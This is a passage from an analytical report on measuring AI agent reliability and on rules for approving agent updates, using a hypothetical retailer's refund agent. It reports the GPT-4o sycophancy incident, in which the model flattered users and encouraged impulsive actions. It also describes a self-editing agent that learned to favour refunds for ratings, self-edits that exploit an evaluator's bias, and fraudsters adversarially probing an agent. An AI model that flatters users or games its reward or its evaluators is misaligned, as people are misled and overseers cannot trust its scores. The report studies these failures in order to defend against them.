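The preprint's formula mistakenly measured only the share of tasks with identical results in every run. It compared the variance of the results with the largest possible variance, but its estimate of the variance was too high by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1). Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. Under the final formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36 instead of zero. For agent B, the expected score with five runs rises from 0.59 under the old formula to 0.71 under the new one. The blog post's range of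 30% to 75% for outcome consistency predates the correction, so the tracker's higher figures are not evidence of progress.

Scores from the new formula still depend on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance. Agent B's expected score would fall from 0.71 towards 0.64 as the number of runs grew. Scores are comparable only if testers used the same number of runs.

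An agent that fails consistently also gets a high score. The weakest agent on the tracker, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. And if an agent makes wrongful payments on fewer than 1 task in 1,000, its consistency in avoiding them must be at least 0.996, however its failures are distributed. Once the agent meets the limit, the retailer therefore learns nothing new about wrongful payments from the score. The score is more useful when applied to whether the agent decides cases correctly, including refusals, because success there may be closer to 90% and two customers with the same complaint may get different answers.

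### Rewording the request

Prompt robustness is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the original ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five new versions of each request. The default style imitates people typing in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer uses the new style throughout the conversation.

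On the tracker, rewording reduced agents' successes by 4% to 24%, and by 10% to 16% for the four highest-ranked agents. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are valid. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover. This is mildly encouraging for the retailer, whose agent works much more like the ones in τ-bench.

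Some of the measured loss may come from rewordings that change the meaning of a task. One published rewording of a flight request turns "3 checked bags" into "a few bags with me", so the agent no longer knows that the customer wants to check them. Another makes a population question easier by asking about Paris instead of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The τ-bench sample is also small. A complete reversal on one of the 26 tasks would change the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, and the robustness score of an agent with 80% success by about 0.05.

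Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope well with broken tools and badly with new wording, but their fault test may have been easy. The test selects a fifth of tool calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each of these calls up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore see a fault on only about 2% of its calls, and an agent that makes ten calls would have about an 81% chance of seeing none.

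A release rule should not set its tolerance as a ratio of success rates. If rewording raises wrongful payments from 0.05% to 0.2% of tasks, that ratio, the robustness score, is 0.9985. The tracker would show it as 1.00, even though failures have quadrupled. The retailer can instead apply its 0.1% limit to reworded cases too. However, five versions of the same 600 cases may provide only as much evidence as 600 tests, because versions of the same case can fail together.

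Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the ratio. If rewording turns 5% of decisions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the score is a perfect 1, even though the rewording changed the decision for one customer in ten. The retailer could set a second tolerance, such as allowing rewording to change at most 1% of decisions. It should first rerun the same cases with the original wording to see how many decisions change anyway, and count only the changes above that number.

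This study reworded customers' requests rather than the deployer's standing instructions, but the retailer could use the same method on its own prompt. It would write several versions of the refund instructions with the same meaning and run them all on the same case files. If the decisions hardly differ, the retailer has some evidence that its next rewording will be harmless too, which would support higher confidence in the no-worse-than claim. The evidence would not extend to an edit that changes the policy.

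### Confidence and referral to staff

An agent that knew when it was likely to fail could pass those cases to a person. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. For calibration, they sorted the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the size of the group. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines the two:

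1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

These scores can differ widely. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to refer. Its Brier score would still be 0.91, higher than that of any agent on the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall measure of predictability, so predictability can rise with accuracy even if agents learn nothing about their own mistakes. This weakens their claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 agents scored lower than they would have by always stating their average success rate.

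Discrimination matters more to the retailer. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of cases and the retailer sends the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence to staff. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it fails, it still fails on 10% of the cases it keeps. If the referred cases include half of the failures, the rate falls to 6.25%. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80.0% success, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. On τ-bench, removing low-confidence tasks improved most models' success rates no more than removing tasks at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better.

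These agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, but the retailer needs the rating before the agent pays. The retailer would therefore have to repeat the measurement at that point.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system behaves reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This seems right, but an agent that referred every case would then count as perfectly reliable even though it would be useless. The retailer should therefore report the shares of cases that the agent decided correctly, decided wrongly and referred.

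The cost of a mistake determines when a referral is worthwhile. If a referral costs 4 dollars in staff time and a wrongful payment loses 40 dollars, the agent should refer any case with more than a 10% chance of a wrongful payment. For a claim of 500 dollars, the cut-off is 0.8%. A confidence scale in whole numbers from 0 to 100 is too coarse for that cut-off, and the retailer would do better to refer all large claims.

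### How bad the failures are

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checked each transcript for broken rules, such as failing to verify a customer's identity or refunding the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. A violation counts even if it causes no harm, because an agent that skips the identity check with an honest caller could also skip it with an impostor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model.

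Each task with a violation gets a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm severity score is 1 minus the average of these weights, and the combined safety score is:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight)

The agent in second place on the tracker broke a rule on 6% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.53, yet its safety score is 0.97. Under this formula, one severe violation lowers the score no more than four minor ones, but a severe failure might cost the retailer a thousand times as much as a minor one. The conversion from the judge's ratings to weights also understates severity. GPT-4o's instructions describe privacy breaches and security problems as "high" severity, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but ratings in that range receive the medium weight.

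The harm severity score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that commits four minor violations and one severe one in 100 tasks scores 0.6. If its developer eliminates the minor violations, the score drops to 0, because the only remaining violation is severe.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare catastrophes, and they recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Averaging within the safety score could hide them too. The retailer can reasonably average small losses that it can absorb and add up over a year, but severe failures need their own limit, as in aviation, where regulators set the strictest targets for the most harmful failures. A refund cap also helps here, if software enforces it and the agent cannot override it.

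### Customers who try to deceive the agent

Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks. Their rules for τ-bench cover an agent that gives in to an emotional appeal or a false claim of authority, but they do not test agents against people who search for weaknesses, and a refund agent will meet such people.

Suppose one wording in 200 leads to a wrongful payment. Honest customers would use such a wording in about 0.5% of cases. A fraudster who tries 20 wordings has about a 10% chance of finding one, and can then reuse or share it. Consistency makes this worse, because a flaw that works every time is easier to exploit than one that works occasionally.

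The retailer therefore needs a separate test in which someone tries to obtain refunds dishonestly and adapts to the agent's replies. In the chemistry study by Lee and colleagues, attacks of this kind exposed failures in GPT-6-Luna that plain requests had missed. To include the result in the overall failure rate, the retailer must also estimate how often attacks occur. If 1% of tasks come from fraudsters who succeed 30% of the time, they alone cause wrongful payments on 0.3% of tasks, three times the limit. The fraudsters' share of tasks could rise quickly once a successful trick becomes known, so the past rate of attacks is a poor guide to next month's.

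### Setting thresholds from the cost of failure

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to profile an agent's reliability. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores before an agent leaves its trial environment, but give no figure for any metric. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from the same group to a US standards agency, says thresholds should depend on the use. For example, a chatbot that handles money needs higher consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. The letter gives figures only for autonomous work where failure could be catastrophic. The group expects such work to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability and says no current agent comes close.

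The benchmarks could not show that an agent met even the lower of those figures. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent made no wrongful payment in any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 2.3%, even assuming that repeated runs of the same task are independent.

A retailer can derive its own limits from the loss it is willing to bear. If it accepts a yearly loss *B* from one kind of failure, handles *N* tasks a year and loses *L* on each failure, the limit on the failure probability is:

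*p* = *B* / (*N* × *L*)

For typical wrongful payments of 40 dollars, the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000 allows a loss of 2,920 dollars a year. The same budget gives much stricter limits for more expensive failures. The cost of the card-details failure below is only an assumption:

| Failure | Cost of each | Limit | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence | Time at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
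| Typical wrongful payment | 40 dollars | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| Large wrongful payment | 500 dollars | 1 in 12,500 | 37,400 | 187 days |
| Disclosing customers' card details | 50,000 dollars | 1 in 1.25 million | 3.7 million | 51 years |

This calculation treats a rare large loss the same as many small losses with the same total. A small retailer that could not survive a loss of 50,000 dollars should set a stricter limit for losses of that size.

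Most of the twelve metrics don't need a threshold for this agent. Whether it looks up the order before or after reading the refund policy hardly matters if the decision is right, although it might matter to an auditor. Variation in running costs affects the budget more than the customers. Discrimination needs a minimum only if the retailer uses the agent's own confidence to decide which cases go to staff. The limits on serious failures matter most, but testing can't show in a reasonable time that the agent meets the strictest of them. The retailer can avoid this problem for card details by giving the agent no access to them.

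## Rules that require each update to be no worse than the last

The retailer can't show each week that the agent still meets every limit, because checking most of the limits takes more tasks than the agent handles between updates. A less demanding rule is to compare each update with the version it replaces and accept it if it does no worse. The agent handles enough tasks to make this comparison for common errors, but the rule lets small losses add up and doesn't test whether the old version was good enough.

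### Regression tests and non-inferiority tests

Regression testing checks whether a new version still passes the tests that the old version passed. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually indicates a new fault. Agents vary between runs, so one new failure is much weaker evidence of a fault. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 independent tests will fail at least one of them 87% of the time. A rule that requires every test to pass again would therefore usually reject this agent even if it hadn't changed.

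An alternative rule is to accept an update unless it scores significantly worse, but the smaller the test, the more likely a worse update is to pass. With 100 tasks per version, a real fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% would go undetected more often than not.

A non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to compare new treatments with established ones, requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The tester first sets a margin *δ*, the largest acceptable loss of performance. The update passes only if the data rule out a loss of *δ* or more, which in practice means that the lower 95% confidence bound on the difference in success rates (new minus old) is above −*δ*.

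If both versions truly succeed with probability *p*, each must attempt about this many tasks:

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *z*_α is 1.645, which limits the chance of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%. *z*_β is 0.842, which gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. For a success rate of 95% and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 5,900 tasks per version, or 29 days of the retailer's customers. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks. Even with this many tasks, the test rejects one in five updates that leave the success rate unchanged. A version that is actually one point better needs about 1,300 tasks for an 80% chance of passing.

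A one-point margin suits the share of cases that the agent decides correctly, but it is far too loose for wrongful payments. If an agent pays wrongly on 0.05% of tasks, an update could raise that rate to almost 1.05%, ten times the retailer's limit, and stay within the margin. Testing against a margin of 0.05 points would require about 24,700 tasks per version, or four months of customers.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

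Testers can often save most of this work by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and a paired comparison removes that source of variation. The required number becomes:

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × *D* / *δ*²

where *D* is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the versions disagree on 2% of tasks, the retailer needs about 1,240 tasks instead of 5,900. At 1%, it needs about 620.

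The saving from pairing depends on whether the agent's failures are random. If they are, two versions with a 95% success rate disagree on 9.5% of tasks, and pairing saves nothing. If the agent keeps failing on the same kinds of case, a small edit will produce little disagreement. The retailer can check this by running the old version twice on the same tasks and counting how often the results differ.

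With a disagreement rate of 2%, last week's 1,400 case files are enough to test this week's update overnight, provided the replay is realistic. A pass also gives some evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the claim that allows it to inherit part of the old version's record. However, a pass shows only that any loss is probably smaller than the margin.

### How small losses add up

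If a rule allows each update to score one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates that all follow the rule could reduce an agent's success rate from 95% to 85%, tripling its failure rate.

The rule permits a loss of at most ten points, and a loss that large is unlikely because an update that loses the full point has only a 5% chance of passing each test. Updates that lose less are more likely to pass. With 5,900 tasks per version, an update that loses half a point passes about a third of the time. A retailer that tested one such update every week and released those that passed would release about ten in 30 weeks and lose about five points.

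Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied it in simulated diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lost less than five points on the other. Requiring an improvement makes sense for agents too, because every update carries some risk, which isn't worth taking if nothing improves.

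Feng, Emerson and Simon compared six approval policies. The figures below, from their 2019 preprint, are the average sensitivity of the final approved version over 50 runs. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. In the other simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved.

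| Policy | What an update must be acceptable against | Gradual decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates permitted | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% |

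The Reset rule requires each update to be no worse than the last, within a margin. When the software declined gradually, Reset approved about nine updates, and scores fell about seven points on both measures, more than the margin for any single update. The Baseline rule, which compares each update with the original, prevented this. But when the software improved first, Baseline approved many later versions that had lost much of the improvement, because the original had become an easy standard to meet.

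BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they compare each candidate with every version approved so far. Unless there is a testing error, no update can fall more than one margin below the best earlier version on any measure. Improvement is slower under these rules, however. Feng and colleagues report that when every proposal was a large improvement, the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average. The preprint's results table instead shows almost no difference at the end and an average gap of about 1.4 points over the period. Either gap is small compared with the seven points that Reset lost.

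### A reference version and an error budget

The simplest way for the retailer to apply this remedy is to keep its best proven version as a fixed reference and compare every candidate with both that version and last week's. The retailer has to be able to run the reference, which it cannot do if the developer withdraws the underlying model.

Lonkar therefore proposes a "bridge test" whenever an organisation replaces its reference. The new reference may perform worse than the old one by at most a stated amount, so the total possible loss is the current margin plus the amounts permitted at earlier replacements. If the retailer uses a one-point margin and replaces its reference four times a year with a half-point tolerance, the agent can lose at most three points in that year. Weekly comparisons with the latest version would permit a loss of 52 points. The calculation holds only if the measure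 and the mix of tasks stay the same.

Each test is also another chance to approve a bad update. If 52 updates were each worse by the full margin, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test would be 93%. BAC limits this risk with an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. Without the window, the budget would eventually run out and even good updates would have little chance of approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

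If the retailer divided a 5% budget equally among 52 weekly updates, each paired test would need about 3,100 tasks instead of 1,240. The retailer doesn't have that many new cases in a week. It could update less often, or widen the margin to 1.5 points, which would reduce the number to about 1,400.

These guarantees assume that conditions stay fairly constant. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and average performance fell below what the original version would have achieved. The retailer could have the same problem during a courier strike, when a version that is generous about missing parcels may look best. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is stable over time before relying on either policy. The follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms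 in non-stationary settings* (2020), is about how to design approval rules for changing conditions.

### Fresh test data

A test gradually loses its value if the people who run it also use it to improve the agent. Suppose the retailer tries 20 prompt edits on the same 1,000 cases, and none of them changes the true success rate of 95%. If failures are random, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average. The retailer would release that edit as an improvement of more than one percentage point, although the gain is due to chance. Staff can also rewrite the prompt to fix particular test cases, which raises the score without helping with similar cases outside the test.

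Lonkar divides the data into three parts. Developers may use one part freely to write updates and another to choose between them. They don't see the third, the audit set, until they have finalised the candidate update, the measures and the margins. If they then change the candidate because of an audit result, the changed version needs new audit cases. Feng and colleagues are similarly strict, using only data collected after the developer has proposed the update.

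New medical data can be expensive, because an expert may have to diagnose every patient. The FDA describes a research project on reusing one central dataset, because assembling a new one for every minor modification may be impractical. Statisticians have methods for reusing data that limit how much developers learn from each test. The retailer can get new data more easily, because its customers supply 1,400 new cases a week, but someone still has to decide the right answer for each.

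### New failures behind an unchanged average

Gains and losses can cancel out in a non-inferiority test, as they do in the robustness score for reworded requests. An agent can keep a 95% success rate after an update even if it now fails only on tasks the old version completed.

New failures can do more harm than the same number of old ones, because people adapt to an agent's weaknesses. The retailer's staff may have learned to check orders that arrive in several parcels. If the new version handles those correctly but fails on orders paid with gift cards, staff will keep checking the split orders and not the gift card ones.

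A paired test contains the information needed to see this. The retailer should list the tasks that changed from success to failure, rerun them several times to rule out random variation, and look for a pattern. It can also set separate margins for important kinds of task. Lonkar calls these "protected capabilities" and requires an update to pass on all of them, however much it improves elsewhere.

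Separate margins for each group require more tasks, though. Missing-parcel claims make up 5% of tasks, so a week provides only 70 of them. If ten groups each have an independent 80% chance of passing, an update that changes nothing has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes slightly more than twice as many tasks in every group. The retailer is probably better off setting separate margins only for the two or three groups where a new failure would do the most harm.

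### Failures that need an absolute limit

A comparison with the old version can't show that either version is acceptable. If last week's agent made wrongful payments on 0.3% of tasks, a replacement with the same error rate passes.

A margin on an average can also miss rare, severe failures. The retailer's limit for disclosing card details was 1 in 1.25 million tasks. A rate of 1 in 1,000 after an update would be 1,250 times that limit, yet it would lower the overall success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for any practical margin to catch. Lonkar, like Rabanser and colleagues, recommends hard constraints for such failures.

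A release rule should contain both the comparison and the limit because they serve different purposes. An update should not perform worse than the reference version by more than the margin, and its rate of wrongful payments should stay below 0.1%, whatever the reference version's rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a strict comparison fails if nobody measures the quality that gets worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

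OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. Before releasing the update, the company ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who were given the new version seemed to like it.

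Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related issues, but its release process did not test for it. Faced with favourable numbers and a vague warning, the company released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

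By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Likewise, if several edits each passed a non-inferiority test, that would not show that they are safe in combination, so the retailer should test the exact version it plans to release.

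The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the A/B test also counted among its measures. This resembles reusing test data, because a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on a measure of approval. OpenAI also says it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

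OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

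Letting testers' judgement block a release is reasonable, but OpenAI did not say how strong or widely shared a concern must be. If any doubt were enough, few updates would ship. A more practical rule may be to delay the release until someone has turned the concern into a test. For instance, if a reviewer thinks the refund agent has become too agreeable, the retailer can replay cases in which customers argued with a correct refusal and count how often each version gives in.

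### Agents that propose their own updates

An agent that edits its own instructions can produce candidate updates much faster than a retailer's staff, and it may learn from misleading signals. Shao and colleagues call the resulting harmful changes "misevolution". Their simulated service agent learned to associate refunds with high ratings, which is much the same mistake as in the GPT-4o update.

Lonkar's gate for such updates combines most of the remedies above. A candidate must beat the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective, stay within the margin of a fixed reference on every protected capability, and satisfy hard rules such as limits on permissions. It must also pass a check on the evaluator. If another model scores the answers, an update may raise the scores by changing the agent's style without improving the work. A tester therefore compares each candidate's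 usual scores with those from a more trusted procedure on separate cases, then subtracts the estimated bias.

Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmful candidates lowered performance by 0.10, but the evaluator overrated them by 0.25. Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. This was close to inevitable, because the bias made a loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.15, well above the required 0.05. With the correction, the gate accepted no harmful candidates. When the evaluator's bias was only 0.10, the uncorrected gate accepted none either. When the separate cases understated the bias, the corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign.

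The guarantee also requires a very large number of cases. In Lonkar's planning example, the true performance is 0.10 above the threshold, and the first candidate needs about 85,000 cases for each measure. The tenth needs about 158,000, because each later candidate gets a smaller share of the error budget. The retailer would take more than a year to collect the cases for one update. The formulas assume the worst possible variation in scores, so less cautious methods would need far fewer cases but more assumptions.

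*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the team behind the health assistant Kicker, uses real models to test a gate that takes fewer resources to run. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the assistant's instructions. The gate runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases, repeats any failures, and may attempt up to two repairs. It accepts a version only if that version meets a standard for usefulness and its measured risk in the worst category is at most 0.1 and no higher than the current version's. A confirmed failure on a case designated as unauthorised disclosure blocks the update even after a repair.

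Kicker tested the gate on two deliberately risky edits. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers, and the other pressed it to empty the inbox, share requested details and ask fewer questions. Across three models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for lack of usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without the gate would have raised violations from 21 of 140 attack runs to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other.

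A gate that rejected everything would have scored 21 out of 21, so the result is weak evidence of how the gate treats good updates. All 20 attempts at repair with standard clauses failed. In a separate experiment, another model rewrote the instructions, and violations by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 9 of 84 attack runs to none, with no loss of usefulness. A broad authority rule that the researchers wrote by hand did equally well. Even if the runs were independent, zero violations in 84 runs would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3.5%. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds provide no statistical guarantee.

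The Kicker gate covers instructions but not memory. In another test, the researchers deleted an entry about a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone. After 11 minutes without activity, an entry had reappeared because the system still had the source conversation and could extract the information again.

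## Which changes require a new evaluation

Kicker's gate tests every edit to the assistant's instructions but no change to its memory. Any release rule has to specify which changes require testing, because neither testing every change nor testing none works.

If every change required the refund agent's full test, the retailer could not keep up with its weekly updates. The test takes 15 days of customers, so 52 updates would need 780 days of testing a year. If staff instead decided case by case, the rule would do little to constrain them, because the people judging whether an edit is minor usually want to release it. They can also misjudge an edit in good faith, as Anthropic did with its cap on the length of Claude Code's messages.

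The alternative is to decide in advance which changes need which tests. The US medical device regulator has worked this out in the most detail. Lawmakers and AI developers use broader triggers, such as a "substantial" modification or a marked gain in capability.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells a medical device in the United States, and again before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated authorisation is slow for software that improves as its maker collects more data. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let the FDA authorise planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, and can then make them without a new application if it follows the plan.

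FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts. The FDA's December 2024 edition describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often the manufacturer expects to make it.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update.
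- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 edition, adds that the impact assessment should compare the device after each change with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the changes. It recommends a table that links every planned change to its tests, so that a reviewer can see if any change has no tests.

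The plan should contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Each change must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer cannot get approval for "improvements to the model" and define them later. Relaxing an acceptance criterion after a disappointing result would change the plan itself, which generally requires a new authorisation.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

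One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained model must significantly lower the false-alarm rate while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's.

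In the first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases it without a new application.

In the second, retraining does not change sensitivity or false alarms, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but needs a new authorisation to do so because the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it. The earlier warning might well benefit patients, but no one has yet shown how often it is right.

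Like the Baseline policy that Feng and colleagues studied, the plan compares every new version with the original and requires an improvement.

Two other FDA examples show how narrow a plan can be. In the first, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change listed in its plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new authorisation. In the second, a manufacturer of software for examining skin lesions may add smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but must go back to the FDA before switching to a heat-sensing camera. It must also do so before offering the software directly to patients instead of doctors, even if the model stays the same.

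### Devices that learn during use

The guidance covers devices that update automatically, a process the FDA also calls continuous learning. The manufacturer has to state which changes software will make without human review. It also has to say whether every device will receive the same update or devices at different hospitals will adapt separately and, if they will, what local conditions justify the difference. The FDA suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates, and encourages them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

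The guidance allows manufacturers to apply for this, but it does not solve the problem. The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates add complexity, and none of the guidance's patient-monitor, skin or ventilator scenarios includes a device that retrains itself between reviews. Limits on acceptable changes are also easier to state for a device with two error rates than for an agent's memory. A manufacturer can have software reject any update that lowers measured sensitivity by more than two points. But a stored sentence such as "this customer is usually honest" has no comparable number, and its effect depends on the later cases in which the agent retrieves it.

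### A change plan for the refund agent

No regulator would review the retailer's plan, but the retailer can borrow the format. Suppose that it expects four kinds of change over the next year:

| Planned change | Test before release | What would fall outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the instructions | Replay of 1,240 recent cases on the new and reference versions, with a one-point margin | Any change to who may receive a refund |
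| New data format from the courier | Replay of cases that use tracking data | A tool that can pay money or alter orders |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Weekly replay with the current memory in place | Notes about when to grant refunds |
| New products on the existing refund terms | Replay of cases that staff have already handled | Products with other terms, such as concert tickets |

Every version would still have to stay below the limit on wrongful payments. If the plan covers 47 of the year's 52 updates, only the other five need the full test. Testing those five takes 75 days in total, compared with 780 days for all 52.

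The memory row is the weakest because enforcing it requires a program that inspects each note before the agent stores it, and that program will sometimes misread one. For example, the service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation could have stored its lesson about refunds in a note that seemed to be about customer satisfaction. The retailer's weekly replay might reveal the effect, but only after the agent had acted on the note for up to a week.

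Someone other than the team that writes the updates should approve the plan and any amendment to it. The FDA can treat a departure from an authorised plan as a breach of the law and may have the devices seized, but a retailer's internal plan can be enforced only if someone has the power to refuse a release.

### "Substantial modification" in law

The European Union's AI Act applies similar logic to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that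 the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. For example, a recruiter might buy a tool for scheduling interviews and rewrite its prompt so that it ranks applicants. The recruiter could then become responsible for the whole system, even without changing the model.

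The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A refund agent is probably not high-risk in any case.

The FDA's ordinary rule covers changes that *could* significantly affect safety, whereas the EU definition covers unplanned changes that *do* affect compliance. Under the EU definition, a provider may therefore have to test a change to find out whether it needed an assessment. A provider that skips the test can sincerely believe that nothing substantial has changed. The EU definition also covers changes to the intended purpose, which are easier to identify because someone can check for them by reading the documents.

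Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate duties that began to apply in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most advanced models can meet them. Signatories write a report justifying each model's release, and must update it when there is good reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. Changes that could do this include further training, access to additional tools and a material change in how people use the model. Signatories also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

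This is the only legal trigger here that mentions tools, and the six-month rule catches gradual changes that no one noticed. But six months is too long for the retailer, which would release 26 versions of its agent in that time. The code also concerns very large harms, such as help with weapons, so the retailer's prompt edits would not affect a model report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify. This commits a developer to a rule before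 a disputed case arises and lets outsiders compare its conduct with that rule, though the developer is free to choose a lenient rule.

### Developers' own triggers

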